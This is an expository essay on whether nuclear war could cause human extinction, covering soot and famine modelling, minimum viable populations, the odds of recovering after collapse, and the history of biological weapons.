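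The committee warns that uncertainty accumulates along this chain. For example, if estimates of the fuel load, the share of fuel that becomes soot and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere are each off by a factor of three in the same direction, the estimate of soot in the stratosphere is off by a factor of 27. By contrast, scientists understand fairly well how the climate responds once the soot is there.

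### How much soot, and how high

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first major study of nuclear winter, known as TTAPS from their initials, in *Science* in December 1983. In their main case, a 5,000-megaton war lowered temperatures in the interior of continents to between −15 and −25 °C. They also found that 100 megatons, if used entirely on cities, would be enough to cause severe cooling. Their model exaggerated the cold because it treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, without winds or warmth from the oceans. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, larger studies later softened the most extreme forecasts but still predicted catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers.

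In 2019 Joshua Coupe, Charles Bardeen, Alan Robock and Toon simulated a present-day war between the United States and Russia with a much better climate model, which included oceans, chemistry in the upper atmosphere and soot particles that grow over time. They used an earlier estimate that such a war would produce 150 Tg of soot, rather than simulating burning cities, and placed that soot in the upper troposphere and lower stratosphere. Summer temperatures in the simulation fell below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. The soot cleared faster than in a 2007 model, but the cooling in the first few years was greater. The team noted that these were the only two comprehensive climate simulations of a war producing 150 Tg of soot.

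In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues added models of crops and fisheries and applied them to six hypothetical wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan, and the sixth involves attacks on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. According to Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine*, surface temperatures fall by 1 to 16 °C across the six wars, and the effects could last a decade or more.

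| Soot | Warheads on urban targets | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1,426 million |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2,081 million |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2,512 million |
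| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5,341 million |

The last column depends on assumptions about how people behave. In this scenario, trade in food stops, people eat all the stored food in the first year, and half of the grain now fed to livestock goes to humans. Each country gives as many people as it can 1,911 kilocalories a day, and everyone else starves. If people also ate all the food that households now throw away, the figure for the largest war would fall to 5,081 million. Far fewer people would die if trade continued and people switched rapidly to other foods, though governments under such pressure might well ban food exports.

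The amount of soot depends on the targets as well as the size of the bombs. Each of the hundred small bombs in the first case produces 50,000 tonnes of soot, while each of the much larger bombs in the last case produces only 34,000, because once an attacker has burned the densest cities, the remaining targets contain less to burn. The last case also requires more warheads than the nine nuclear states together had deployed in January 2026, and uses all of them on urban areas.

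In 2018, a team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached a very different result for the smallest war in the table, fought with a hundred 15-kiloton bombs. When they placed 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13 km up, their climate model gave much the same cooling as Robock's group had found. But they also simulated the fires, with fuel based on a suburban part of Atlanta. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot across the whole war, and the vast majority stayed below 12 km, where weather would soon remove it. None of their climate simulations with soot at the heights found in the fire simulations produced a nuclear winter.

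Robock and colleagues objected that an American suburb has far less to burn than a dense South Asian city and that the simulation covered only the first part of the fire. Reisner's team replied that extra fuel would not burn freely if rubble covered it or the fire ran short of oxygen. A 2020 study led by Benjamin Wagman at Lawrence Livermore, another main American weapons-design laboratory, suggests that much of the dispute is about the amount of fuel. In its model, smoke from fires with little fuel stayed low and washed out quickly, while smoke from fires with plenty of fuel rose high enough to cool the climate for years. The National Academies add that most existing smoke-plume models cannot properly represent moisture, clouds and rain. This could bias the results in either direction, because condensing water releases heat that lifts the smoke, while rain brings it down.

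Ladish finds Reisner's side more convincing, but he is quite uncertain and notes that Reisner's team has not published an analysis of a full-scale war. A war with 4,400 warheads would burn many kinds of city, some with far more fuel than suburban Atlanta, so the result for a hundred small bombs can't simply be scaled up.

Ross points out that the two sides divide largely by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have tended to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have questioned it. He argues that the laboratories benefit from a military posture that nuclear winter would discredit, since a country that burned its enemy's cities might starve along with everyone else. Many of the university scientists also have a stake in the answer, because they hope their findings will weaken the case for a first strike. These interests are a reason for others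 to repeat each side's work, but this is difficult for the Los Alamos work because its data and code are not easily available. On the university side, a few researchers have done most of the work, and many of their papers rely on the same few simulations.

### The American and United Nations studies

The National Academies published their report in June 2025. The committee that wrote it had access to classified information during the first phase of its work, and it proposed four war scenarios for future researchers to model.

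| Scale | Warheads | Who fights, according to The Cipher Brief |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 2,000 | Russia and the United States |
| Moderate | 400 | China and the United States |
| Small, regional | 150 | Countries such as India and Pakistan |
| Very small | 1 | One state, to demonstrate its resolve |

All the targets in the National Academies committee's scenarios are in the Northern Hemisphere. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire everything they had, but the committee considers it more likely that they would use about half their arsenals, because a government would keep weapons in reserve against other enemies. Studies from 1975 and 1985 also assumed the use of about half. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said that only the larger scenarios would be likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere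 to have global effects. Whether the smaller ones did would depend on the circumstances.

The report does not estimate how many people would die in any of these wars. The committee did no modelling and did not link its scenarios to particular outcomes, and fallout was outside its remit. As a rough estimate, if each of the 2,000 warheads in the committee's largest scenario produced as much soot as the average warhead in Xia's largest war, the total would be about 68 Tg, which is between the amounts at which Xia's team expects 2.5 billion and 5.3 billion people to starve. The true amount could be higher if the warheads fell on the densest cities, or close to zero if most fell on remote missile silos.

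Ladish finds some reassurance in the American war plans. He has spoken to officials responsible for them and says they know about nuclear winter and could reduce the risk by avoiding cities. But Scouras, who works at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and has served on the staff of a congressional commission, writes that the US Department of Defense "simply does not consider nuclear winter" in its policy or military planning. Individual planners may well understand a danger that their department leaves out of its plans. The plans are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many cities they target, and there is even less evidence about Russian planning.

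The United Nations has started its own study of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, describes a group of 21 scientists who will report to the General Assembly in 2027. They will study climate, farming, public health, the world economy and radiation, including the fallout that the American committee had to leave out. The panel took evidence from governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026).

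Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and is one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters at its first meeting in September 2025 that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. The panel has not yet published any findings, and none of the famine studies so far supports that claim.

Other recent statements are easy to misread as claims about extinction. In October 2026 a commission of 37 experts convened by *The Lancet* ranked nuclear war and the malicious use of AI highest among 17 threats to human health. Benton (2026), in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*, reports the finding as a danger to "humanity as we know it". A world with a billion hungry survivors and no working states would fit that phrase but would not be extinction. The commission measured threats in years of healthy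 life lost, which is useful for comparing very large harms but not for determining whether anyone would survive. In November Pugwash, the scientists' organisation that grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, published *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from a workshop in Stockholm.

### Who could still eat

The most pessimistic modellers estimate that a war could put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. In Xia's simulation of that case, the world's crops provide about 90% fewer calories in the third and fourth years after the war. Of the 6.7 billion people in the study, based on 2010 population data, 360 million die in the explosions and 5.3 billion have no food by the end of the second year. Even if these groups don't overlap, about a billion people remain alive.

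Many of the survivors would be in the Southern Hemisphere. Australia is the clearest exception to the general starvation in Xia's results. Without foreign trade, wheat would supply almost half of the country's calories, and in the model the cooler weather barely harms Australian spring wheat or even helps it. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries, though both would probably have to deal with refugees from Asia and elsewhere. The sea would still provide some food everywhere, since the growth of plankton, on which fish ultimately depend, falls by 37% rather than 90%. But wild-caught fish supply only a small part of what people eat now.

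Losing trade could be as serious for these countries as losing sunlight. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which hardy crops New Zealand could grow if all its trade stopped, including trade with Australia. It excludes food stored for export, because that food is mostly dairy products and frozen meat and would help only for a while. Growing enough wheat would still require fuel, spare parts and fertiliser, and most New Zealanders don't live on farms.

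Ladish expects some farming to continue near the equator, where summers cooled by about 5 °C in the 2007 simulation, compared with 10 to 30 °C in the north. He also expects small groups to seize and guard food stores that could feed them for years while they found other sources. ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after a disaster, has examined seaweed, simple greenhouses and protein from microbes grown in tanks. To prevent extinction, at least in the first decade, these options would need to feed only a few thousand people who could have children. Luke Oman, who co-authored the 2007 simulation study, put the chance that a 150 Tg war would kill everyone at no more than 1 in 10,000.

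Hunger would not be the only danger. Soot heats the stratosphere and damages the ozone layer. In simulations of a 150 Tg war, the smoke blocks ultraviolet light at first, but as it clears, several years of very strong ultraviolet follow. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses these simulations to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. Even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands, which is a serious public-health problem but would add very little to the toll of a famine that could kill hundreds of millions. Another 2026 study, by Lamilla Cuellar and colleagues, found that frost would reach deep enough into the ground to disrupt drinking-water supplies across large parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Nobody had examined this before, which suggests that there are other harms researchers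 have not yet discovered.

In a lecture at Stanford in October 2026, Toon, who co-wrote TTAPS, compared nuclear war with the asteroid impact that helped to kill the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of the lecture, describes the environmental effects of the impact as physically similar to those of nuclear war but more extreme, and adds that about 75% of known species died out. It also says that estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth.

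The two cases differ greatly in scale. Toon also worked with Bardeen and others on a 2017 simulation of the impact, which used 15,000 Tg of soot, a hundred times as much as the largest war in Xia's study. In the simulation, too little light reached the ground for plants to grow anywhere for more than a year, and land temperatures fell by as much as 28 °C. Scientists still dispute how much of the darkness came from soot rather than dust and sulphur. A hundredth of the soot would also do more than a hundredth of the harm, because the first few teragrams block more light than later ones do. But 150 Tg would still leave enough light for wheat to grow in Australia. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, note that some scholars think a few human populations would survive even an impact of that size.

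The crop models are the most doubtful part of the case for survival. Researchers built them for ordinary farming, and experiments on how crops grow in the dim light of a nuclear winter are still under way. Most climate simulations also stop after 15 or 20 years. If the error is larger than expected, several hundred million more people could starve. The error would have to be very large, and the same almost everywhere, for everyone in the tropics, in Australia and along the coasts of the southern oceans to starve.

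### Scouras and the argument from larger arsenals

Scouras draws the firmest conclusion from this evidence. He calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk that might kill billions and set civilisation back centuries, but not an existential risk. He thinks that in every credible scenario, people would survive to repopulate the Earth.

Scouras supports this with a history of failed predictions. The first was the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which Robert Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and other physicists discussed at a seminar in Berkeley in 1942. Later predictions involved fallout, ozone loss and then nuclear winter. He thinks honest ignorance explains some of these failures, but he also suspects that some opponents of nuclear weapons exaggerate because they believe the threat of extinction will persuade more people than the threat of a lesser catastrophe.

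His own account of the science makes it hard to be so certain. He writes that analysts can estimate only lower bounds for the consequences of a nuclear war and that the truth may be significantly worse. He also describes how Starfish Prime, a high-altitude test in 1962, produced a much stronger electromagnetic pulse than scientists had expected and went on to destroy every commercial satellite in low orbit. That supports Schell's warning against assuming there were no more surprises.

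The two positions do not quite contradict each other. Analysts can be very unsure whether a war would kill one billion people or six billion and still be fairly sure that it would not kill the last few thousand, because the death toll depends on cities and harvests in general, while extinction depends on whether the best-placed communities survive. The evidence supports no more than "fairly sure", and Ladish's wording fits it better. He puts the chance that a full-scale war would cause extinction below 1% but warns that large uncertainties in the models remain. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins similarly conclude that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Scouras also uses "existential" to mean extinction, so his argument does not rule out a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

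The strongest challenge to Scouras is that his argument, like Ladish's, depends on the arsenals that exist now. Ladish says extinction could become more likely if countries deployed many more warheads or changed their design. Such a change could happen quickly. The United States went from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, when the total yield of its arsenal peaked at about 20,500 megatons. If all those bombs had exploded at ground level, and each megaton had spread fallout over 8,000 km², as Ladish estimates, the fallout would have covered 164 million km², more than all the land on Earth. This calculation does not account for overlapping fallout, fallout over water, or the large share of a hydrogen bomb's energy that comes from fusion, which leaves less radioactive material behind. Even so, it shows that one country's arsenal in 1960 was large enough for extinction by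 fallout to be taken seriously.

New designs could have the same effect with fewer weapons. In 1954 Teller's laboratory proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, about 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested, but nobody built it.

Larger arsenals would add less to nuclear winter, because the soot comes from cities and there are only so many of them. Suppose 3 million km² of urban land carried 20 kg of fuel per square metre, all of it burned, and 2% became soot, all of which reached the stratosphere. The total would be 1,200 Tg, eight times the amount in the largest war in Xia's study but less than a tenth of the amount in the simulation of the asteroid impact. The practical limit is lower, because nobody could burn everything so thoroughly. Even so, several hundred teragrams might destroy the harvests that keep people alive in the 150 Tg case, and the reassuring results for Australia would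 no longer apply.

To kill everyone, a huge arsenal would also have to explode in the right places. Governments build weapons to use against enemies, and even at the height of the Cold War neither superpower had much reason to attack Patagonia or New Zealand. Larger arsenals would make extinction physically easier, but they wouldn't give anyone a motive to cause it. However, a war with tens of thousands of ground bursts could spread lethal fallout to many more neutral countries than a war today could.

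At the 2025 growth rate of about 130 usable warheads a year, the world's stockpile would take more than four centuries to return to its 1986 peak. But the end of New START removed the main legal obstacle to a faster build-up, and Russia and the United States could put some of their stored warheads back on missiles and bombers without building anything new.

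## Extinction that follows from collapse

Nuclear war could also end humanity slowly. In the famine studies, about a billion people survive, but they might be unable to sustain themselves over the following decades, or to rebuild before something else killed them. *Identifying geographic hotspots for post catastrophe* also distinguishes surviving a catastrophe from surviving the collapse that follows.

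The argument starts from a war that destroys the nuclear powers and world trade. Humanity could then die out in any of three ways. The survivors could be too few, too scattered or too weak to sustain a population. They could live on for thousands of years without rebuilding industry, until a natural disaster killed them. Or a second man-made disaster could kill them while they were still weak. Anyone who rejects the argument has to answer all three possibilities or show that civilisation would not collapse everywhere.

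### The extent of the collapse

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher for the Forethought Foundation, published one of the few detailed analyses of whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government failing at once for more than six months.

Modern supply systems give some reason to fear this. Power companies, banks and hospitals share reserves, which saves money in normal years but lets one failure cause others. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which volunteers each ran an imaginary company supplying electricity to ten cities. Those who could move power between cities were 35 times more likely to have a blackout in all ten. A war would also cut off trade in fuel, and New Zealand's only oil refinery stopped refining in 2022.

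On the other hand, about 45% of the world's people, or 3.7 billion, live outside the nuclear states and their alliances. Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia have their own oil, farmland and power stations. Most of the experts Rodriguez consulted thought it exceedingly unlikely that every region would fail at once, even if a pandemic killed half of humanity. Such a pandemic would be easier to withstand than nuclear winter, because it would leave the climate and machinery intact. A war as large as the worst one in the famine studies might well bring down most governments, but nobody has shown that it would bring down all of them. A single industrial country that kept working could help the rest recover.

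### How few people could start again

The minimum viable population is the smallest population with a good chance of lasting. Some estimates of it consider only genetics. A population with an effective size of N loses a share 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation. (Effective size is usually well below the head count because it accounts for some people having many children and others none.) With N = 50, the loss is 1% a generation, and 67% of the variation remains after a thousand years, or about 40 generations, compared with 96% for N = 500.

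In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed those two sizes as rules of thumb: 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to stay adaptable in the long run. In 2014 Richard Frankham and colleagues suggested doubling both. Rodriguez's range of 100 to 1,000 people matches the doubled figures, but those are effective population sizes, so the actual number of people would have to be higher.

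Estimates that allow for storms, epidemics and other bad luck are also higher. In a 2007 review of 212 species, Lochran Traill and colleagues found a median estimate of about 4,200 individuals, not far below the forecasting tournament's threshold of 5,000.

Far smaller groups have founded lasting populations. In 1790 nine mutineers from HMS *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with eighteen Polynesians. Within about ten years, murder, accident and disease had killed all but one of the men, yet nearly 200 people lived there by 1856. Rodriguez notes that the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

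Founding groups that failed are easier to overlook than those that survived. Polynesians settled Pitcairn and nearby Henderson Island centuries before the *Bounty* arrived, and both communities vanished after trade with the larger island of Mangareva ended. The Norse colony in Greenland, which had perhaps 2,000 people, died out or left in the fifteenth century. Genetics probably had little to do with either failure, so a group large enough to avoid inbreeding can still fail to last.

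### The chance that every group fails

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and asks whether each would lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, after a war that also involved biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

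The middle row is close to the worst of the famine simulations. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

Fit and well-equipped people can die quickly without the right knowledge. The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior in 1861, partly because they ate nardoo, a fern that destroys vitamin B1 unless it is prepared properly, which the local people knew how to do. But between one and two billion people today live by small-scale farming, and other survivors would have knives, lighters, tarpaulins and libraries. Rodriguez checked a popular survival manual and found almost everything the lost expeditions had needed to know. She also estimates that leftover supplies would last the survivors in the middle row between a year and a decade or more, giving them time to learn.

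Scattering looks like a smaller problem. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the land, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rodriguez expects them to meet at rivers, along roads and in ruined cities, unless fear of infection kept them apart for a generation.

Her main argument is a probability calculation. If each of n groups has a chance q of dying out, and the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is q^n. For 800 groups of 1,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, that is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. For 80 groups of 10,000 with the same chance, it is 45%, though she thinks 99% is much too pessimistic for groups of that size.

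These results depend heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Suppose there is an even chance that the post-war world is very harsh, giving each group a 99.99% chance of dying out, or somewhat milder, giving each a 98.01% chance. The average is still 99%, but the chance that all 800 groups die out rises from 1 in 3,000 to about 46%. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared conditions, such as the cold and psychological shock, would raise the risk. Distance makes the groups' fates more independent, because a drought in Chile does not kill anyone in Tasmania. Her judgements are a first attempt, and she says she spent no more than ten hours on any one question.

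### Food without sunlight

Cold and darkness are the conditions most likely to affect survivors everywhere. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), the engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce suggested producing food with little or no sun by growing mushrooms on dead trees, making sugar from wood, raising bacteria on natural gas, and feeding leaves and crop waste to cattle. Denkenberger later helped found ALLFED, which has studied these foods in more detail.

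At 2,100 kilocalories a day each, the present world population needs about 1.5 billion tonnes of dry food a year. In 2024 Florian Jehn, Denkenberger and colleagues simulated seaweed growth after a 150 Tg war and found that seaweed would still grow well in tropical seas, where the cooling would bring up nutrients from deeper water. They estimated that farms could produce the equivalent of 45% of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Much of that would have to go to animal feed and fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it.

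Most of these methods depend on a working economy. Seaweed farms need enormous lengths of rope, making sugar from wood requires converted paper mills, and the bacteria need steel tanks, electricity and a gas supply. Crops that tolerate cold could grow in the tropics after a war, but farmers now grow most of them much further from the equator, so somebody would have to ship the seed. In an ALLFED study, also from 2024, Morgan Rivers and colleagues concluded that such changes could greatly reduce the famine if trade continued. Without trade, surplus food in a country like Australia would not reach people in a country like Bangladesh.

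Rodriguez estimates that the Earth might support only about 10 million people if cooperation broke down so badly that they went back to hunting and gathering. Another estimate is ten times higher. Advanced subsistence farming could feed perhaps three billion in a normal climate. Even 10 million is 2,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction.

Five thousand survivors would eat about 1,100 tonnes of wheat a year. A medium-sized cargo ship holds some 30,000 tonnes, enough to feed them for about 25 years if the grain kept that long. Humanity would therefore probably avoid starving to extinction even if it couldn't produce food without sunlight, though doing so could save billions of lives.

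### Recovery and its false precedents

Europe's recovery after the Black Death, which optimists often mention, is a weak comparison for recovery from a worldwide collapse. Survivors of the plague had more land and tools each, and wages rose. But the plague left ploughs, barns and animals intact and barely affected the harvests, and most people already knew how to farm. Even so, England did not regain its former population until the seventeenth century. Hiroshima had some trams running three days after the bomb, but it could draw on the rest of Japan, whereas survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no outside help.

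In a draft she wrote in 2019–20 and published in 2022, Rodriguez supposes that the survivors' descendants go back to hunting and gathering. She warns that parts of the draft are probably wrong. After the last ice age, farming began independently in several regions within a few thousand years, so she expects it to return quickly in a suitable climate. Industrialisation has happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to it, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and favourable institutions, though a single case is not enough to tell how rare.

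Rodriguez's best guess is that the step from farming to industry takes 10,000 years, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. *How long until recovery after collapse* describes research by Wand and Hoyer, who found that regions typically took about 2,500 years to complete an earlier part of that step, from early farming to the most complex pre-industrial societies.

Books, scrap metal and inherited institutions would speed up recovery, which Rodriguez estimates would be 3 to 90 times as fast as the original development. Recovery would then take 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one. Most of the gain comes from a factor of 5 to 10 for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without that factor, recovery would be about 0.5 to 9 times as fast as the original development, so it might be slower.

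Humanity also has to last that long. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's past survival to estimate upper limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction. The record of our species suggests the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and likely below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests it is likely below 1 in 870,000. The table shows the chance of surviving until recovery at each of these limits.

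| Time to recover | 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 a year | 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 95.8% | 76.8% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 68.4% | 9.5% |

Rodriguez used the lowest of these risks for her headline odds of recovery, 97% to 99.99%. With the highest, her worst case is 32%, although the odds would be only 9.5% if recovery took the full 33,000 years. All three limits come from populations that had not just been through a nuclear war, and a few thousand hungry survivors might be more fragile. She now thinks lasting stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did then, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

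### Spent fuels and ores

The first industrial societies began with coal and oil that were easy to reach. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a manual for rebuilding civilisation, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people have already used up the easily accessible oil. A second industrialisation would have to take a different path. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes his answer to whether it could be done without any fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult".

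Survivors would probably have some coal. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could reach the coal without deep shafts. But one large mine in a country that a nuclear war had probably destroyed would be little use to survivors in Argentina. Today's miners also dig that coal with machines that survivors could not make.

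Charcoal is the main substitute for coal. If a hectare of managed woodland yields about a tonne of charcoal a year, matching the heat from Britain's coal in 1850 would take about 450,000 km² of woodland. That is about twice the area of Great Britain, but only around 1% of the world's forests. Brazilian ironworks already use charcoal. A small population could start with charcoal and add water and wind power. Growth would be slower, since growing wood for furnaces would take up land that could be farmed.

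Spent ores are a weaker objection, because mining moves metal to the surface and leaves it there. The world's buildings, vehicles and machines contain several tonnes of steel for every person alive, and far more for each survivor. Some other materials would be harder to replace. For example, people have already mined most of the easily accessible volcanic sulphur, so survivors would have to extract sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, to make sulphuric acid for fertiliser. Shortages like these could add centuries to a recovery, but the evidence does not show that they would prevent one. A second or third collapse would be more dangerous, as Rodriguez also thinks, because each society would use up some of what the next one needed.

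### A second disaster and Shulman's indirect risk

Rodriguez deliberately leaves a second catastrophe, such as one caused by leftover weapons, out of her estimates. If the nuclear powers fired about half their warheads, as the National Academies committee expects, thousands would remain. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to use them. One reader replied that survivors might get weapons working again before they had restored law or diplomacy, which could make a partial collapse more dangerous than a complete one. The danger would fall a little over time, because most modern warheads would lose much of their force without fresh supplies of tritium, half of which decays about every 12 years.

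The researcher Carl Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, agrees with Ladish that today's nuclear arsenals are very unlikely to cause extinction directly. He adds that governments in an all-out war would be much more likely to use their other weapons too, including pandemic pathogens. In a later discussion he argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, because a war could end the cooperation that controls other dangerous technologies and change which societies develop them, and with what values. His example is a war that ruins Russia and the NATO countries shortly before somebody builds very powerful AI. China would then dominate the world, which he thinks would make a permanent dictatorship considerably more likely.

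The war in this example doesn't have to kill everyone or even cause a worldwide collapse, so most of the evidence about survivors and harvests doesn't count against the example. The effect doesn't have to be large either. If a nuclear war raised the chance of a later existential catastrophe from 10% to 12%, that increase of 2 percentage points would be 200 times Oman's upper estimate of 1 in 10,000 for direct extinction after a 150 Tg war.

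But nobody has measured that increase, and published guesses vary widely. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* adds up several pathways to estimate a 1% to 2% chance of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100. A reader's comment on Ladish's article mentions two models that Denkenberger published in 2022, in which a full-scale nuclear war reduces the value of the long-term future by 24% in one and 7% in the other. The reader thinks both figures are too high. Even the direction of some effects is uncertain. A war that destroyed the chip factories of Taiwan and South Korea might delay powerful AI by decades, which would give people more time to make it safe or to fight over it.

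Sceptics also reply that nuclear war is not special, because a severe pandemic or a long depression could also break up alliances and bring dictators to power. The depression of the 1930s helped to do this in Germany without killing a large share of the population. Sceptics are also suspicious when people turn to less well-understood dangers after the better-understood ones prove smaller than feared. Neither reply shows that the indirect risk is small. Large wars have redrawn borders and replaced governments more quickly than almost anything else, and it would be surprising if the largest war in history did not change the politics of later technology.

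The release of biological weapons is the easiest of Shulman's indirect effects to assess, because assessing it requires less guessing about future politics. The Soviet Union developed pathogens for use in a war of this kind. A war could also wreck the hospitals, laboratories and vaccine factories that would otherwise contain an outbreak. To kill all the survivors, a pathogen would have to reach isolated groups after most travel had stopped.

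## Biological weapons and other means of killing everyone

An attacker with ten times as many nuclear warheads can hit ten times as many targets. Contagious pathogens, by contrast, reproduce in the people they infect. If infections doubled every three days, a single case would become 8 billion after 33 doublings, or about 100 days. An attacker who started with ten cases would reach that number only about ten days sooner. The size of the attacker's stockpile therefore hardly affects how far the disease spreads, which depends on how people meet and move.

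Epidemics slow down long before they reach everyone, because fewer and fewer people can still catch the disease. In the standard model, which assumes that people mix at random, a disease whose first cases each infect three others misses about 6% of the population. Today that would leave nearly 500 million people uninfected, in addition to those who caught the disease and recovered.

Defenders can also stop a disease from spreading with quarantine or a vaccine, an opportunity they don't have against an explosion. Nobody can aim a disease that spreads by itself, and it would probably infect the country that released it, so it is a poor weapon for anyone who hopes to win a war and survive.

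### Who would be left

If a disease infects a share r of humanity and kills a share f of the people it infects, the number of survivors is 8.2 billion × (1 − r × f).

| Share infected | Share of those infected who die | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 4.5 billion |
| 99% | 99% | 163 million |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 16 million |
| 100% | 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.99% | 100% | 820,000 |

The last two rows give the same total, but the survivors' circumstances would be very different. If everyone caught the disease and one person in 10,000 recovered, a city the size of London would have about 900 survivors. They would probably be immune, but most would have lost everyone they knew. If instead the disease killed everyone it infected but missed one person in 10,000, many survivors would live in whole communities on islands, in remote valleys or at Antarctic bases. They would still have their families,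 boats and skills, but a single infected visitor could kill them all.

Rodriguez thought extinction fairly unlikely if 800,000 people survived, even after a nuclear winter. Whether a disease could leave fewer than 5,000 survivors would depend on the most isolated groups.

Isolation has protected islands from pandemics before. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its ports, and the influenza pandemic killed nobody there. Officials in neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship from Auckland dock, and about a fifth of the population died. The Federated States of Micronesia kept COVID-19 from spreading in the community until July 2022. But closing a port only helps if officials notice the danger in time, and most islands now depend on ships for fuel and medicine.

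Diseases also tend to become less deadly as they thin out their hosts. In 1950 Australian scientists released a virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, and the population fell from about 600 million to about 100 million in two years. Milder strains then took over, because a rabbit that lived longer infected more other rabbits. Resistant rabbits also multiplied, and Australia still has a great many rabbits. Disease contributed to only 3.7% of the extinctions of wild species recorded between 1500 and 2008.

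None of this rules out a pathogen that people deliberately made worse than anything in nature. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for judging the risk from engineered pandemics or laboratory accidents.

### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, and within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The Soviet programme was the largest in history. It employed tens of thousands of people at its height and worked on both contagious and non-contagious diseases. President Boris Yeltsin admitted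 its existence in 1992.

The Soviet Union could build its biological weapons programme without anyone in Moscow wanting humanity dead. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, found little evidence of how the leadership meant to use the weapons. A large secret organisation backed by a suspicious government could apparently keep going without a clear plan for war. South Africa also ran a far smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

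In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and outsiders argued over the explanation until 1994, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. People do not catch anthrax from each other, so the outbreak did not spread further.

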